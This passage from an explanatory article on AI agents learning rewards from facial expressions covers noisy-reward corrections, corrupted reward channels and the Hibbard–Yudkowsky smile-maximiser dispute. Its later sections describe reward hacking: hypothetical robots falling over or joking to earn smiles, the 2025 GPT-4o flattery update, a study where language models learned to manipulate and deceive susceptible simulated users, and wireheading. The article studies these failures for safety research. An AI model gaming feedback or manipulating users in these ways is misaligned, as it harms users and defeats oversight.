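| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 |

Nonverbal signals slightly improved three of the four programs. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers reported the best version of each program and had many more versions to choose from once they added the nonverbal signals. They had four ways of presenting the questionnaire answers and about 20 ways of presenting the nonverbal signals, so there could be as many as 80 combinations.

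Every program also had the questionnaire answers, including how much the player liked each partner's behaviour. The study therefore shows that faces may add a little information to what people say about their preferences, but not how well an agent could do with the face alone.

In the program the researchers examined most closely, the most useful nonverbal signals involved blinking, raised outer brows, lowered lip corners and stretched lips. Smiling was not among them. Adding information about the game raised the best score from 0.56 to 0.60.

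In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a player who looked confused and upset because an alien had just hit her spaceship and she had lost her first life. An agent could easily have taken her expression as criticism of its help. It could have avoided this mistake by checking what had happened in the game, without getting any better at reading her face.

Candon began her doctorate hoping to build agents that learned only from implicit feedback. She told AIhub that this turned out to be "just so hard", and she moved on to combining implicit and explicit feedback. By 2025, her system used a "good job" or "bad job" button together with people's physical actions. For instance, if a robot hands someone the cheese and they put it aside, they probably didn't want it yet. She planned to add facial reactions later.

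Candon's dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (2026), covers facial expressions in a separate chapter, and its final learning model combines button presses with physical actions. Leaving faces out of the model doesn't show that they would be useless to it. But putting the cheese aside is easier to interpret than a frown, because it shows which object the person is responding to and changes what the robot should do next.

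### Rewards from brain signals

Some researchers have measured brain activity instead of facial expressions. One signal they use is the error-related potential, a brief change in the brain's electrical activity when someone notices a mistake. Scalp electrodes can detect it even if the person's expression doesn't change.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that converts brain signals into a stream of rewards. The system trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and put down objects while avoiding an obstacle. The arm did significantly better than one that received only occasional rewards, and about as well as one that received frequent, hand-designed rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) continued this research later the same year.

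Using brain signals avoids the step from feeling to expression, where much of the information about reward seems to get lost, so a person's politeness or naturally still face would matter less. But an agent would still have to work out which event caused the signal, and a person can notice a mistake without minding it. The person also has to wear electrodes, which is reasonable for someone controlling a prosthetic arm but a lot to ask of someone using a robot vacuum.

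## Treating an expression as a noisy measurement of reward

An agent that learns from faces or brain signals treats each reaction as a measurement of reward, and every measurement contains errors. Collecting more reactions removes some errors, but it also makes the agent more confident in estimates that are still distorted by others. A simple equation separates the two kinds.

### The measurement equation

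Suppose a camera gives observer i a smile score y after each event. We can write that score as

y = aᵢ + bᵢr + cᵢ(s) + ε

- r is the reward.
- aᵢ is the observer's baseline.
- bᵢ is the observer's gain. If it is negative, this person smiles more at failures.
- cᵢ(s) is the effect of the situation s on this person's face, apart from the reward. A guest in the room or a funny accident could both change it.
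- ε is random error, such as a misreading by the camera or a smile at a passing thought.

The four invented observers compared earlier fit this equation if success has a reward of +1 and failure −1. The typical observer has a baseline of 4 and a gain of 2, which gives scores of 6 for success and 2 for failure. The high-baseline observer has a baseline of 7 and the same gain. The low-gain observer has a gain of 0.5, and the reversed observer has a gain of −2.

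Averaging n reactions to the same kind of event divides the typical size of the random error by √n but leaves the other terms unchanged. If random error typically throws one score off by 3 points, it typically throws the average of 100 scores off by only 0.3.

Random error slows learning but doesn't bias it. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, brain signals helped train a robot arm even when they came from people whose signals were hard to decode, as we would expect if the decoder's mistakes were mostly random.

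Averaging helps less when the errors are related, as they are when someone is in a good mood all afternoon. If the errors in every pair of scores have a correlation of .1, averaging a million scores reduces the error no more than averaging 10 scores with independent errors.

A baseline and a positive gain don't change how one person's scores rank different outcomes, as long as the situation has no effect. But they can distort comparisons between people. Suppose a robot tries one way of loading the dishwasher in front of the high-baseline observer and fails, and the observer's expression scores 5. It then succeeds with another method in front of the low-gain observer, whose expression scores 4.5. If the robot pools the scores, it will prefer the method that failed. Subtracting each person's baseline gives −2 for the failure and +0.5 for the success, which restores the right order.

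The situation term can reverse the order of two outcomes even for one person. Suppose the typical observer finds falling cups funny, which adds 5 points to the smile. A dropped cup then scores 7 on average (4 − 2 + 5), while a cup that reaches the table scores 6. If random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, a robot ranks the two outcomes correctly about 41% of the time after seeing one reaction to each, and less than 1% of the time after seeing 100 reactions to each.

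### How much one smile tells the agent

In the simplest case, an outcome is either good or bad and the observer either smiles or doesn't. We assume that the two outcomes are equally likely and that the observer smiles after 95% of good ones. For bad outcomes, we use 90%, the share of frustrated students who smiled while describing their trouble with the web form. That figure counts people rather than outcomes, so it is only an illustration.

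Bayes' rule gives the probability that a smile marks a good outcome:

P(good | smile) = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 51.4%

The smile raised the agent's estimate by 1.4 percentage points. A straight face would have lowered it to 33%, but this observer keeps a straight face only 7.5% of the time.

Averaged over both possibilities, checking this observer's face for a smile provides about 0.007 bits of information. An error-free answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers provides one bit, so an agent would need at least 150 such checks to match it.

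An agent can also use Bayes' rule to combine several reactions to the same kind of outcome. Each smile multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and each straight face multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5, so one straight face cancels about 13 smiles. EMPATHIC's belief update works the same way, with probabilities from a neural network.

An observer who can tell different smiles apart learns more about the outcome than one who only checks for a smile. The people who judged the students' smiles labeled 84% of the delighted smiles "delighted", but also 46% of the frustrated ones. If delight stands for a good outcome and frustration for a bad one, a "delighted" label raises the probability of a good outcome from 50% to 65% (0.84 ÷ 1.30). A "frustrated" label raises the probability of a bad outcome from 50% to 77%. A label provides about 0.12 bits of information on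 average, which is 18 times as much as checking for a smile but only an eighth of what an error-free label would provide.

### Correcting for known error rates

An agent that knows how often it misreads each outcome can correct for the errors on average. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives the correction for programs that learn to sort examples into two classes from partly wrong labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) extends it to agents that learn from rewards.

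The correction needs two error rates. Let e₊ be the probability that the agent reads a good outcome as bad, and e₋ the probability that it reads a bad outcome as good. If it reads every smile as good, e₊ is 0.05 and e₋ is 0.90 in the smile example. Suppose the true rewards are +1 and −1. The agent needs one score for a smile, u, and another for a straight face, v, that average out to the true reward in both cases:

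0.95u + 0.05v = +1

0.90u + 0.10v = −1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.05(u − v) = 2, so the two scores must be 40 apart. The solution is u = +3 and v = −37. The general formulas, for a good reward r₊ and a bad reward r₋, are

u = [(1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋] ÷ (1 − e₊ − e₋)

v = [(1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊] ÷ (1 − e₊ − e₋)

The denominator is the difference between the two smile rates (95% minus 90%), so the closer those rates are, the larger the scores have to be.

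A score of −37 for a straight face is right on average, even though no outcome is worse than −1. After a bad outcome, the agent records +3 nine times in ten and −37 one time in ten, which averages −1. However, the scores have a variance of 144, or a standard deviation of 12. To estimate the reward of a bad outcome with a standard error of 0.5, the agent needs 144 ÷ 0.5² = 576 reactions.

| | Smile or straight face | Human raters' labels |
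|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes read as bad (e₊) | 5% | 16% |
| Bad outcomes read as good (e₋) | 90% | 46% |
| Corrected score for a "good" reading | +3 | +1.84 |
| Corrected score for a "bad" reading | −37 | −3.42 |
| Variance after a bad outcome | 144 | 6.9 |
| Reactions needed for a standard error of 0.5 | 576 | 28 |

The correction adds no information. If the agent scored each smile +1 and each straight face −1, good outcomes would average +0.9 and bad ones +0.8, so good outcomes would still rank higher. The correction makes that difference 20 times larger, but it also makes the random error 20 times larger.

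Correcting the scores is useful because the uncorrected ones have the wrong zero point. Suppose the true reward is 0 for leaving the cup where it is and −1 for dropping it. The robot should leave the cup if it would otherwise drop it. But if the uncorrected score for a drop is +0.8, the robot will keep trying to carry the cup no matter how often it fails.

Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the long-run value of each action, still finds the best policy when it learns from corrected rewards. Their upper limit on the number of observations needed grows with 1 ÷ (1 − e₊ − e₋)². For the smile example, the limit is 400 times the one for an agent that sees the true rewards.

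They also tested the correction on simulated tasks. In one, a program balances a pole on a moving cart and can score up to 200. At a high noise level, the program averaged 17.2 when it learned from the noisy rewards, 185.8 when the rewards were corrected using known error rates, and 189.3 when it estimated the error rates itself.

#### When the agent gets the error rates wrong

The estimation method that worked for the pole would fail on the smiles. For each action in each situation, it takes the most frequent reading as the true reward and counts the others as errors. If an observer smiles at 90% of failures, the most frequent reading will be a smile whether the agent succeeds or fails, so the agent would treat every outcome as good.

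The method also assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same true reward. Wang and colleagues explain that without this assumption, an agent cannot distinguish errors in the readings from real variation in the reward. For example, the robot would see the same expressions from an owner who enjoys nine out of ten deliveries to the wrong room as from one who dislikes all ten but smiles at nine.

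Even a small mistake in the error rates can undo the correction. Suppose the agent uses +3 and −37, but this observer smiles at 93% of bad outcomes instead of 90%. Bad outcomes then average +0.2 instead of −1. Twenty-four students are too few to estimate a smile rate to within three percentage points, so an agent that relied on the 90% figure could easily assign positive reward to bad outcomes.

With more than two levels of reward, the error rates form a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each reading for each true reward. The correction inverts this matrix, which works badly if two of its rows are nearly the same. In the simulated taxi study, reactions to losing $1 looked very similar to reactions to losing $5, so a corrected estimate of the difference between these losses would be extremely unstable.

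With three or more reward levels, errors can also change which policy looks best, even when the error rates are the same in every situation. An observer may laugh at complete failures but not at slight ones, so complete failures get a higher average reading despite their lower true reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) models such errors for continuous rewards by dividing the rewards into intervals and using a confusion matrix.

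### Why faces alone do not reveal the sign

All of these corrections assume that the agent knows whether this person's smiles are more common after good outcomes or after bad ones. Natarajan and colleagues make this assumption by requiring the two error rates to add up to less than 1. In the smile example they add up to 0.95, but if the observer smiled at 96% of failures, they would add up to 1.01 and a smile would be slight evidence of failure.

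An agent cannot check this requirement by watching faces. In the measurement equation, changing the sign of both the gain and the reward leaves the score exactly the same:

bᵢr = (−bᵢ)(−r)

Suppose a robot serves tea in two ways, and its owner smiles at 95% of the servings made one way and 90% of those made the other. She may like the first way better and smile when pleased, or she may dislike it and smile when things go wrong. Any recording of her smiles is equally likely under both explanations, so a million more servings would not help the robot choose between them.

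Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) use the same kind of mirror image to prove a more general result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Each situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a reward that some unknown function may have altered. For any such world, there is a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the altering function changes so that the agent's observations stay the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it collects 80 points of true reward over 100 steps in one world, it collects 20 in the other.

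Without any assumption about how the observed reward relates to the true one, every agent's worst-case shortfall, compared with an agent that knows the true reward, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. The robot can't tell whether the shower reward or its reward for baking cakes is false.

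Even given the mirror argument, some assumptions are more reasonable than others. Most people probably smile more when they are pleased, so a robot can sensibly start from that assumption.

#### Using failure as an anchor

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, found a way to determine the sign without labelling any individual event. Their agent looks for two things together, a policy and a decoder that turns feedback into an estimate of reward. It tries to make the estimated reward as high as possible compared with the estimate for random actions. If feedback depends only on the true reward, this difference equals

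(success rate of the policy − success rate of random actions) × D

where D is how much higher the decoder scores feedback after successes than after failures. A reversed decoder makes D negative. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so the agent can also get a positive result by pairing a reversed decoder with a policy that fails on purpose.

The agent can rule out a reversed decoder if random actions usually fail. Suppose only one of ten actions is right in each situation and the decoder makes no errors apart from possibly being reversed. The best policy raises the success rate from 0.1 to 1, an improvement of 0.9 over random actions. With the decoder reversed, the worst policy looks best, but it appears to improve on random actions by only 0.1. The agent can therefore choose the direction with the larger difference. With two actions, both differences are 0.5, so the method fails.

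The assumption about random actions fits a household robot quite well, since there are many more ways to drop a cup than to put it on the table. The assumption about feedback does not fit as well, because it rules out the situation term. An observer who laughs at spectacular accidents could mislead the decoder no matter how rarely random actions succeed.

Later papers relax the second assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) allows the feedback to contain the agent's action, as when a video of an observer's face also shows the robot's arm. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) allows the feedback to depend on the context, including the user, and gives algorithms whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero with experience.

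Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, apply the idea to recommender systems, where the same signal can mean satisfaction for one user and active dislike for another. Such systems usually interpret signals the same way for everyone, but theirs learns different interpretations for different users. A robot would need to do the same if an expression indicated high reward in one observer and low reward in another. However, recommender systems have far more interactions to learn from than a robot with one owner.

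### Calibrating on known outcomes

The most direct way to find someone's baseline, gain and sign is to record their reactions to outcomes whose value the agent already knows. Cui and colleagues did this when they paid observers according to the taxi's earnings. They expect one reaction mapping to be useful for people in general, but one trained for a particular person or task to work better. They add that training a mapping for each person might protect groups whose faces are poorly represented in the original recordings.

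Hoque and colleagues found some support for a personal approach. For a few of the MIT students, frustrated and delighted smiles clearly differed in strength, but the difference disappeared when the researchers averaged their data with everyone else's. A robot that served one of those students might be able to use this difference, which a general model would miss.

The observer in the smile example would need about 430 labelled successes and 430 labelled failures for calibration, which would take almost six months at five labels a day. The robot would also have to fail on purpose or wait until it had made enough mistakes.

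The robot could collect examples faster by showing its owner a game with small payments, as Cui and colleagues did. But this assumes that the owner's face reacts to losing a dollar in a game as it would to a broken cup, and someone who laughs about the dollar may react differently to the cup.

### Errors that depend on the situation

If an observer laughs at falling cups but not at cold tea, a single pair of error rates will be wrong for both situations. The agent can instead take the situation as an input and learn how the observer reacts in each one. This requires labelled outcomes from every kind of situation that changes the observer's expression. If every attempt at a task has failed so far, the agent can't separate the effect of the failure on the observer's expression from the effect of the task.

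Including the situation also makes the mapping harder to reuse for other tasks, a problem that EMPATHIC avoided by leaving it out.

Research on explicit feedback shows why such errors are hard to remove afterwards. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates teachers who compare two examples of an agent's behaviour and make mistakes that depend on what they see, such as erring more often when the two examples are similar. Existing methods identify such mistakes less easily than purely random ones, and agents perform poorly when these mistakes stay in the data.

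The same problem is likely to affect faces. A program that looks for inconsistent labels can catch an owner's occasional smile at a broken plate. But if the owner smiles at every broken plate, the labels are consistent and the program won't detect the error.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to model such mistakes in people's choices between two answers from a language model. It assumes that each person first forms a real preference, which a separate process sometimes reverses with a probability that depends on the answers. Training alternates between estimating this probability and improving the language model. On data with this kind of noise, the method predicted preferences more accurately than a standard one that ignores reversals.

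This two-step model resembles the chain from feeling to expression, in which a displeased person may smile. But it can recover the real preferences only if its assumptions about the reversals are right. The mirror argument applies here too, because a program that allowed any pattern of reversals could fit the same choices with the opposite preferences.

### Ignoring weak readings and blank faces

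An agent could also ignore readings it is not sure enough about. If it learned only from readings that are at least 75% likely to be right, it would never learn anything in the smile example, because a smile is right 51% of the time and a straight face 67%.

Under the same rule, an agent using the human raters' labels would accept every "frustrated" label, at 77%, and reject every "delighted" one, at 65%. It would then learn only from apparent failures and might conclude that nothing it did was good. Using Bayes' rule on every reading avoids this problem because weak evidence moves the estimate less. Both approaches depend on knowing the error rates.

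An agent that counted every neutral face as disapproval would receive constant negative reward. It could instead treat neutral faces as missing data and leave them out. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) handles skipped feedback this way in its simulations, where labels disappear at random and the missing ones have no weight in training.

An agent can safely leave out blanks only if they are equally common after good and bad outcomes. That assumption is reasonable when the owner has turned away from the camera, but it is wrong for the observer in the smile example, who keeps a straight face after 10% of failures and 5% of successes. If the agent left out those straight faces, it would learn only from smiles, which would be equally positive for every outcome.

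The 2026 paper based its tests on simulated teachers from an earlier benchmark, B-Pref. These teachers skipped a comparison when both examples were too poor or uninformative to judge, so a skip was a sign that the agent might be doing badly. A robot should therefore record whether it saw a still face or no face, and learn from labelled examples what its owner's still face means.

### Asking for explicit feedback

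An agent that is unsure what an expression means can ask its owner. If the owner's answer is right 95% of the time, it carries about 0.71 bits of information, more than 100 checks for a smile like the one in the example would provide. Cui and colleagues also see implicit feedback as a supplement to explicit teaching rather than a replacement.

Explicit feedback can determine the sign as well. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) describes a robot that can detect a teacher's gestures, such as pointing left, without knowing what they mean. It learns how to use them from a reward function or the teacher's feedback on its actions. A robot could learn what its owner's smile means in the same way, by occasionally asking, "Was that all right?"

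How often the robot has to ask depends on how informative the face is. A robot that asks whenever it is less than 75% sure would ask after about two-thirds of its actions if its readings were as good as the human raters' labels. With simple smile detection, it would ask after every action, so its owner would gain nothing from the camera.

This approach assumes that explicit answers are mostly right, which is not always true. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) analyses two sets of human judgements about a simulated robot hand turning a pen. People's choices contradicted the task's programmed reward 60% of the time in one set and 55% in the other. An agent that trusted these answers would have learned a reversed sign. People may have been judging something sensible that the programmed reward left out, but the agent would still have failed as measured by that reward.

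The same paper added artificial errors to judgements about a simulated four-legged robot. As the share of wrong judgements approached 50%, every method that learned from the judgements got worse. This agrees with the error-rate formulas, whose denominator reaches zero when both error rates are 50%.

An answer and an expression may also share the same error. Someone who smiles politely at a robot after a poor delivery may press "good" out of politeness too. If the robot treats the smile and the answer as independent evidence, it will become too confident. A less direct measure, such as whether the person moves the cup afterwards, might be more useful than a second polite response.

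### Limits on learning from a corrupted reward

Everitt and colleagues also studied agents that know something about how their rewards go wrong. In one case, the agent knows that only a few situations, perhaps as few as two, give false rewards. It can move freely between situations, most of which are reasonably good. It treats each observed reward as evidence about the true one and uses Bayes' rule to choose the best action.

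Such an agent can still do almost as badly as possible. After exploring, it settles on the situation that seems most likely to have a high true reward. But whichever it picks, that situation could be one of the false ones in another possible world that looks the same. With ten situations that might be false, the agent can lose 0.9 points per step out of a maximum of 1, and more experience does not help. This is a worst case, and the agent could lose much less in a typical world.

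Wang and colleagues reach a more hopeful result than Everitt and colleagues because they assume a different kind of error. In their model, errors are random and equally common in every situation, so an agent that knows the error rates can work out the true reward from repeated readings. In the model by Everitt and colleagues, a situation that produces a false reading produces the same one every time. A person who always laughs after dropping a cup is closer to this second model.

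The solution is to let the agent learn about a situation while it is in a different one. An agent that can judge the shower only from inside it will never discover the short circuit. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each one from at least one situation that it knows to be safe. It can also learn them by majority vote if it observes each one from more than 2q situations, where q is the greatest number that could give false readings. For example, three situations are enough if at most one is unreliable.

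One practical version is to occasionally ask a person for a careful evaluation. A household robot could ask its owner about the dropped cup in the evening, after she has stopped laughing and had to sweep up the pieces. It could also show her a recording on several days and compare her reactions.

The majority vote works only if the error comes from the situation in which she reacts. If she laughs at the recording every time because falling cups are funny, all three reactions contain the same error and the majority vote is wrong too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that systematic human misjudgements probably need different assumptions from sensor faults.

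## What happens when an agent is rewarded for causing smiles

The error rates discussed so far apply when the observer's face is used as evidence about an outcome that the agent caused for some reason other than to get a smile. If programmers give the agent a point for every smile, it gains from anything that makes the observer smile, and smiles may stop accompanying good outcomes, however closely they did so before.

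Suppose a robot makes 100 trips to bring its owner a cup of tea. She likes getting the tea, but she finds it funniest when the robot falls over.

| What the robot does | Trips | Trips that draw a smile | Smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the cup | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| Spills the tea | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Falls over and breaks the cup | 10 | 90% | 9 |

Of the 51 smiles, 36 follow a delivery, so 71% of smiles indicate success. A robot that earns a point per smile will learn to fall over on every trip. It then collects 90 smiles per 100 trips, none of which follows a delivery. The owner still reacts to each event as before, and the camera makes no mistakes. Smiles no longer indicate success because the robot now controls how often it delivers and how often it falls.

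Some agents that learn from faces are already rewarded for causing smiles. The car robot in *DQN-TAMER* got +1 for a happy face, whatever had caused it. The taxi that Cui and colleagues built instead used reactions to work out which objects were valuable, then drove towards them.

### Hibbard's proposal

The best-known proposal to build an agent's goals on human expressions comes from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) predicted that people would develop intelligent machines within about 100 years, and machines much more intelligent than themselves shortly after. He did not think rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could control them, because rules are ambiguous and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes as a lawyer would.

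Hibbard wanted to give the machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more powerful ones, whose behaviour would be reinforced when people were happy and discouraged when they were unhappy.

Beyond counting smiles, Hibbard's machines would learn to predict future happiness and might value measures of health and wealth. He warned against reducing their values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machines to act like a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention where it is most needed. The proposal still depended on a program that could tell from outward signs whether someone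 was happy.

### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticized the idea on a mailing list in 2003. He argued that a machine with these values could satisfy them with "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. He said the machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people.

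Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would act on a model of the world that predicted the long-term effects of its behaviour. The model would link happiness to family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness to loneliness and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, whose liking for warmth, milk and smiles grows into a much richer love for its mother. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, and that it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

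The comparison assumes what Hibbard needed to prove. A better model of the world helps a machine predict which actions will lead to happy faces, but it does not change what the machine is rewarded for. If a drug really did produce happy faces for life, a more accurate model would give the machine more reason to use it. The reason Hibbard would not drug his wife is presumably that he cared about many things besides her tone of voice.

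The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence with a hard-wired smile recogniser would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006) answered that by the time anyone could build such a machine, its recogniser would be more accurate than a person and would not mistake the pictures for human smiles. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because the machine was supposed to be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

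Yudkowsky (2006) denied that there was a contradiction. He argued that the machine is its code, so it does not check that code for mistakes and reject the wrong parts. It may understand that its makers would hate the pictures, but that knowledge makes no difference unless the code gives it some weight. He also thought correction would come too late, because the makers' frowns would count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

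The next day, Hibbard (2006) asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. Yudkowsky meant friendliness, but the smiley-face example made this easy to miss, because mistaking a picture for a person looks like a failure of intelligence.

Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was criticising an old version of the proposal. In 2004, Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with two learning processes. The first would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. The second would learn how to behave, reinforced by happiness as the first process defined it.

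The revision is an improvement in that people could correct the recogniser when something new came along. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since the revised machine could mass-produce whatever its recogniser classified as a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The revision is also partly circular, because the people who judge whether the recogniser is right are those it classifies as people. If it classified a talking doll as a person, the doll's agreement would count as evidence that the classification was right.

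### Fooled recognisers and real smiles

Two failures are confused in this dispute. The agent can produce something that its recogniser wrongly classifies as a smile, or it can cause real smiles without the good that used to come with them.

Yudkowsky analysed the first failure in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. Suppose a program learns what a smile is from three pictures of smiles and a collection of pictures of frowns, cats, boats and cars. It later encounters a molecular smiley-face. The training pictures fit a rule that counts this object as a smile and a rule that doesn't equally well, so they give the program no basis for choosing between the two.

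A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule labels each image yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Training pictures eliminate only the rules that mislabel them. Which of the remaining rules the program learns depends on its built-in preferences, such as a preference for simple rules.

This count shows that good training results don't guarantee good results elsewhere, but not that failure is likely. It applies equally to recognising cats, and programs recognise new photographs of cats very well. Hibbard was also right that engineers could train even a simple neural network to distinguish smiley-faces from human faces.

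The stronger argument is that an agent can search for mistakes that random testing would miss. Suppose a recogniser wrongly accepts one in a million of the images that an agent could produce. A test on 10,000 random images would probably find no errors, but an agent that tried a billion images would find about a thousand and be rewarded for continuing to use them. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a similar 2011 argument by Yudkowsky that even a million training examples might not rule out every tiny face that a machine could engineer.

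A perfect recogniser would prevent the first failure but not the second. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines that Hibbard teaches a machine exactly which human expressions are smiles. The machine pleases its programmers while that is the only way it can get smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies. Hibbard's reply about accuracy doesn't address this case. One commenter on the essay found the tiny faces very implausible and suggested instead an AI that drugs the water supply to make everyone content.

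Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, rejected all scenarios of this kind. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine that checks its plans with its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone without checking first. He also argued that an intelligent machine would know its reasoning could be wrong and would take protests as a sign of error.

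His first point is good if checking is a rule about which actions the machine may take. If approval is one more quantity for the machine to maximise, Yudkowsky's objection stands. The second point confuses errors in the machine's beliefs with errors in its goal. A machine that is uncertain about its beliefs has a reason to look for better evidence about how to get smiles, but no reason to stop pursuing them unless its designers have also made it uncertain about its goal.

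Loosemore expected machines to behave more safely if many weak constraints acted together, so that no single goal dominated. He cited the seven billion people then alive as working examples of such a system. People's many values may be why few of them would drug a relative to see her smile, but they still often flatter each other for approval.

### Cheap smiles at home

A household robot rewarded for causing smiles could get them without doing the good that smiles usually accompany. For example, it may get more smiles by telling jokes instead of washing the dishes, since people smile more at funny things than at useful ones.

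Company can also increase smiling. Fridlund's participants smiled more, but reported no more happiness, when they merely believed that a friend was watching the same video. A robot rewarded for smiles could learn to tell its owner that a friend is watching too.

A robot that serves several people could also raise its score by choosing whom to serve. Suppose a care-home robot divides its time between two residents, with these invented rates of smiling:

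| Resident | Smiles when the robot helps | Smiles when the robot just stands there |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 70% | 60% |
| Reserved | 30% | 5% |

The robot gets twice as many smiles by standing next to the expressive resident as by helping the reserved one. Yet its help raises the reserved resident's rate of smiling by 25 percentage points and the expressive resident's by only 10. If these increases reflect how much the help is worth, the reserved resident benefits more. Subtracting each person's usual rate of smiling from the reward would make the robot favor helping the reserved resident in this case. But the robot could then increase its reward by lowering the usual rate, for instance by being dull in the morning and charming in the afternoon.

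The sketching network that Jaques and colleagues trained is the closest real example, though a mild one. Drawing smiling cats may have been an easy way to get some smiles, but people also preferred the new drawings, so a little optimisation for smiles seems to have done more good than harm.

An agent rewarded for each smile may learn to charm people faster than it learns to help them. Working out from a face whether an outcome was good is hard, as the contest results showed, while detecting a smile is much easier. The agent therefore has a fairly clear signal to learn from, but it measures smiling rather than good outcomes.

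This matters for newer systems that adapt their behavior to people's expressions. If the delivery robot that complimented a woman on her laugh had also earned points for smiles, it might have earned more from the compliment than from stopping in the right place next time.

### Observers who perform for the camera

People can adapt too. An owner who notices that the robot repeats whatever she smiles at may start smiling on purpose when it does something right. We should expect this on the view that expressions are tools for influencing others.

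An owner who smiles deliberately for the agent can make the signal clearer, as seems to have happened with the museum visitors who believed their expressions were training a game character. But her smile is then explicit feedback, and she has to keep giving it.

Cui and colleagues tried to keep observers from performing in their taxi experiment by not telling them how the recordings would be used. It would be much harder to hide this from an owner who lives with a robot for a year, and she would have a right to know. A reaction mapping trained on people who were not performing may therefore work less well the longer its user has had the robot.

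Some deliberate expressions would also mislead the robot. If the robot apologises at length and starts the task again whenever its owner frowns, she may soon learn to smile at a badly made bed so that the robot leaves. The robot would record a success and make the bed the same way tomorrow. Someone else might keep a straight face all day to avoid teaching it anything. In both cases, the person chooses an expression based on how the robot will use it, so error rates measured before the robot started learning no longer apply.

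### Training on thumbs-up ratings

The best-documented case of an AI system that learned to please people at their expense involved ratings rather than facial expressions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

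OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Tests with a small share of users had looked good before the release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

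This resembles the second failure. The thumbs-up ratings were real and nobody had manipulated the count, but they recorded whether people liked a reply when they read it, not whether the reply was good for them. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others. A check of 20 random users would include none of that 2% about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

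Neither case involved a camera, and the users in the experiment were language models, so extending the results from ratings to faces is an inference. People press a rating button rarely and deliberately, but their facial expressions change all day, often without their noticing. An agent that learned from faces would therefore have far more signs of approval to learn from, and its users would have less chance to think before giving them.

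### Defences and where they fail

The most promising defence is to give the agent a goal that lies behind the face. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the alternative in a short equation. An agent that maximises the signal it receives has the utility function

u(s) = d(u′(s))

where s is the state of the world, u′(s) is the reward before any tampering, and d is whatever the agent has done to the signal. If the agent can make d return 1 for every input, it gets the highest possible score in any state, including one in which the kitchen is on fire. An agent that values u′(s) itself gains nothing from changing d.

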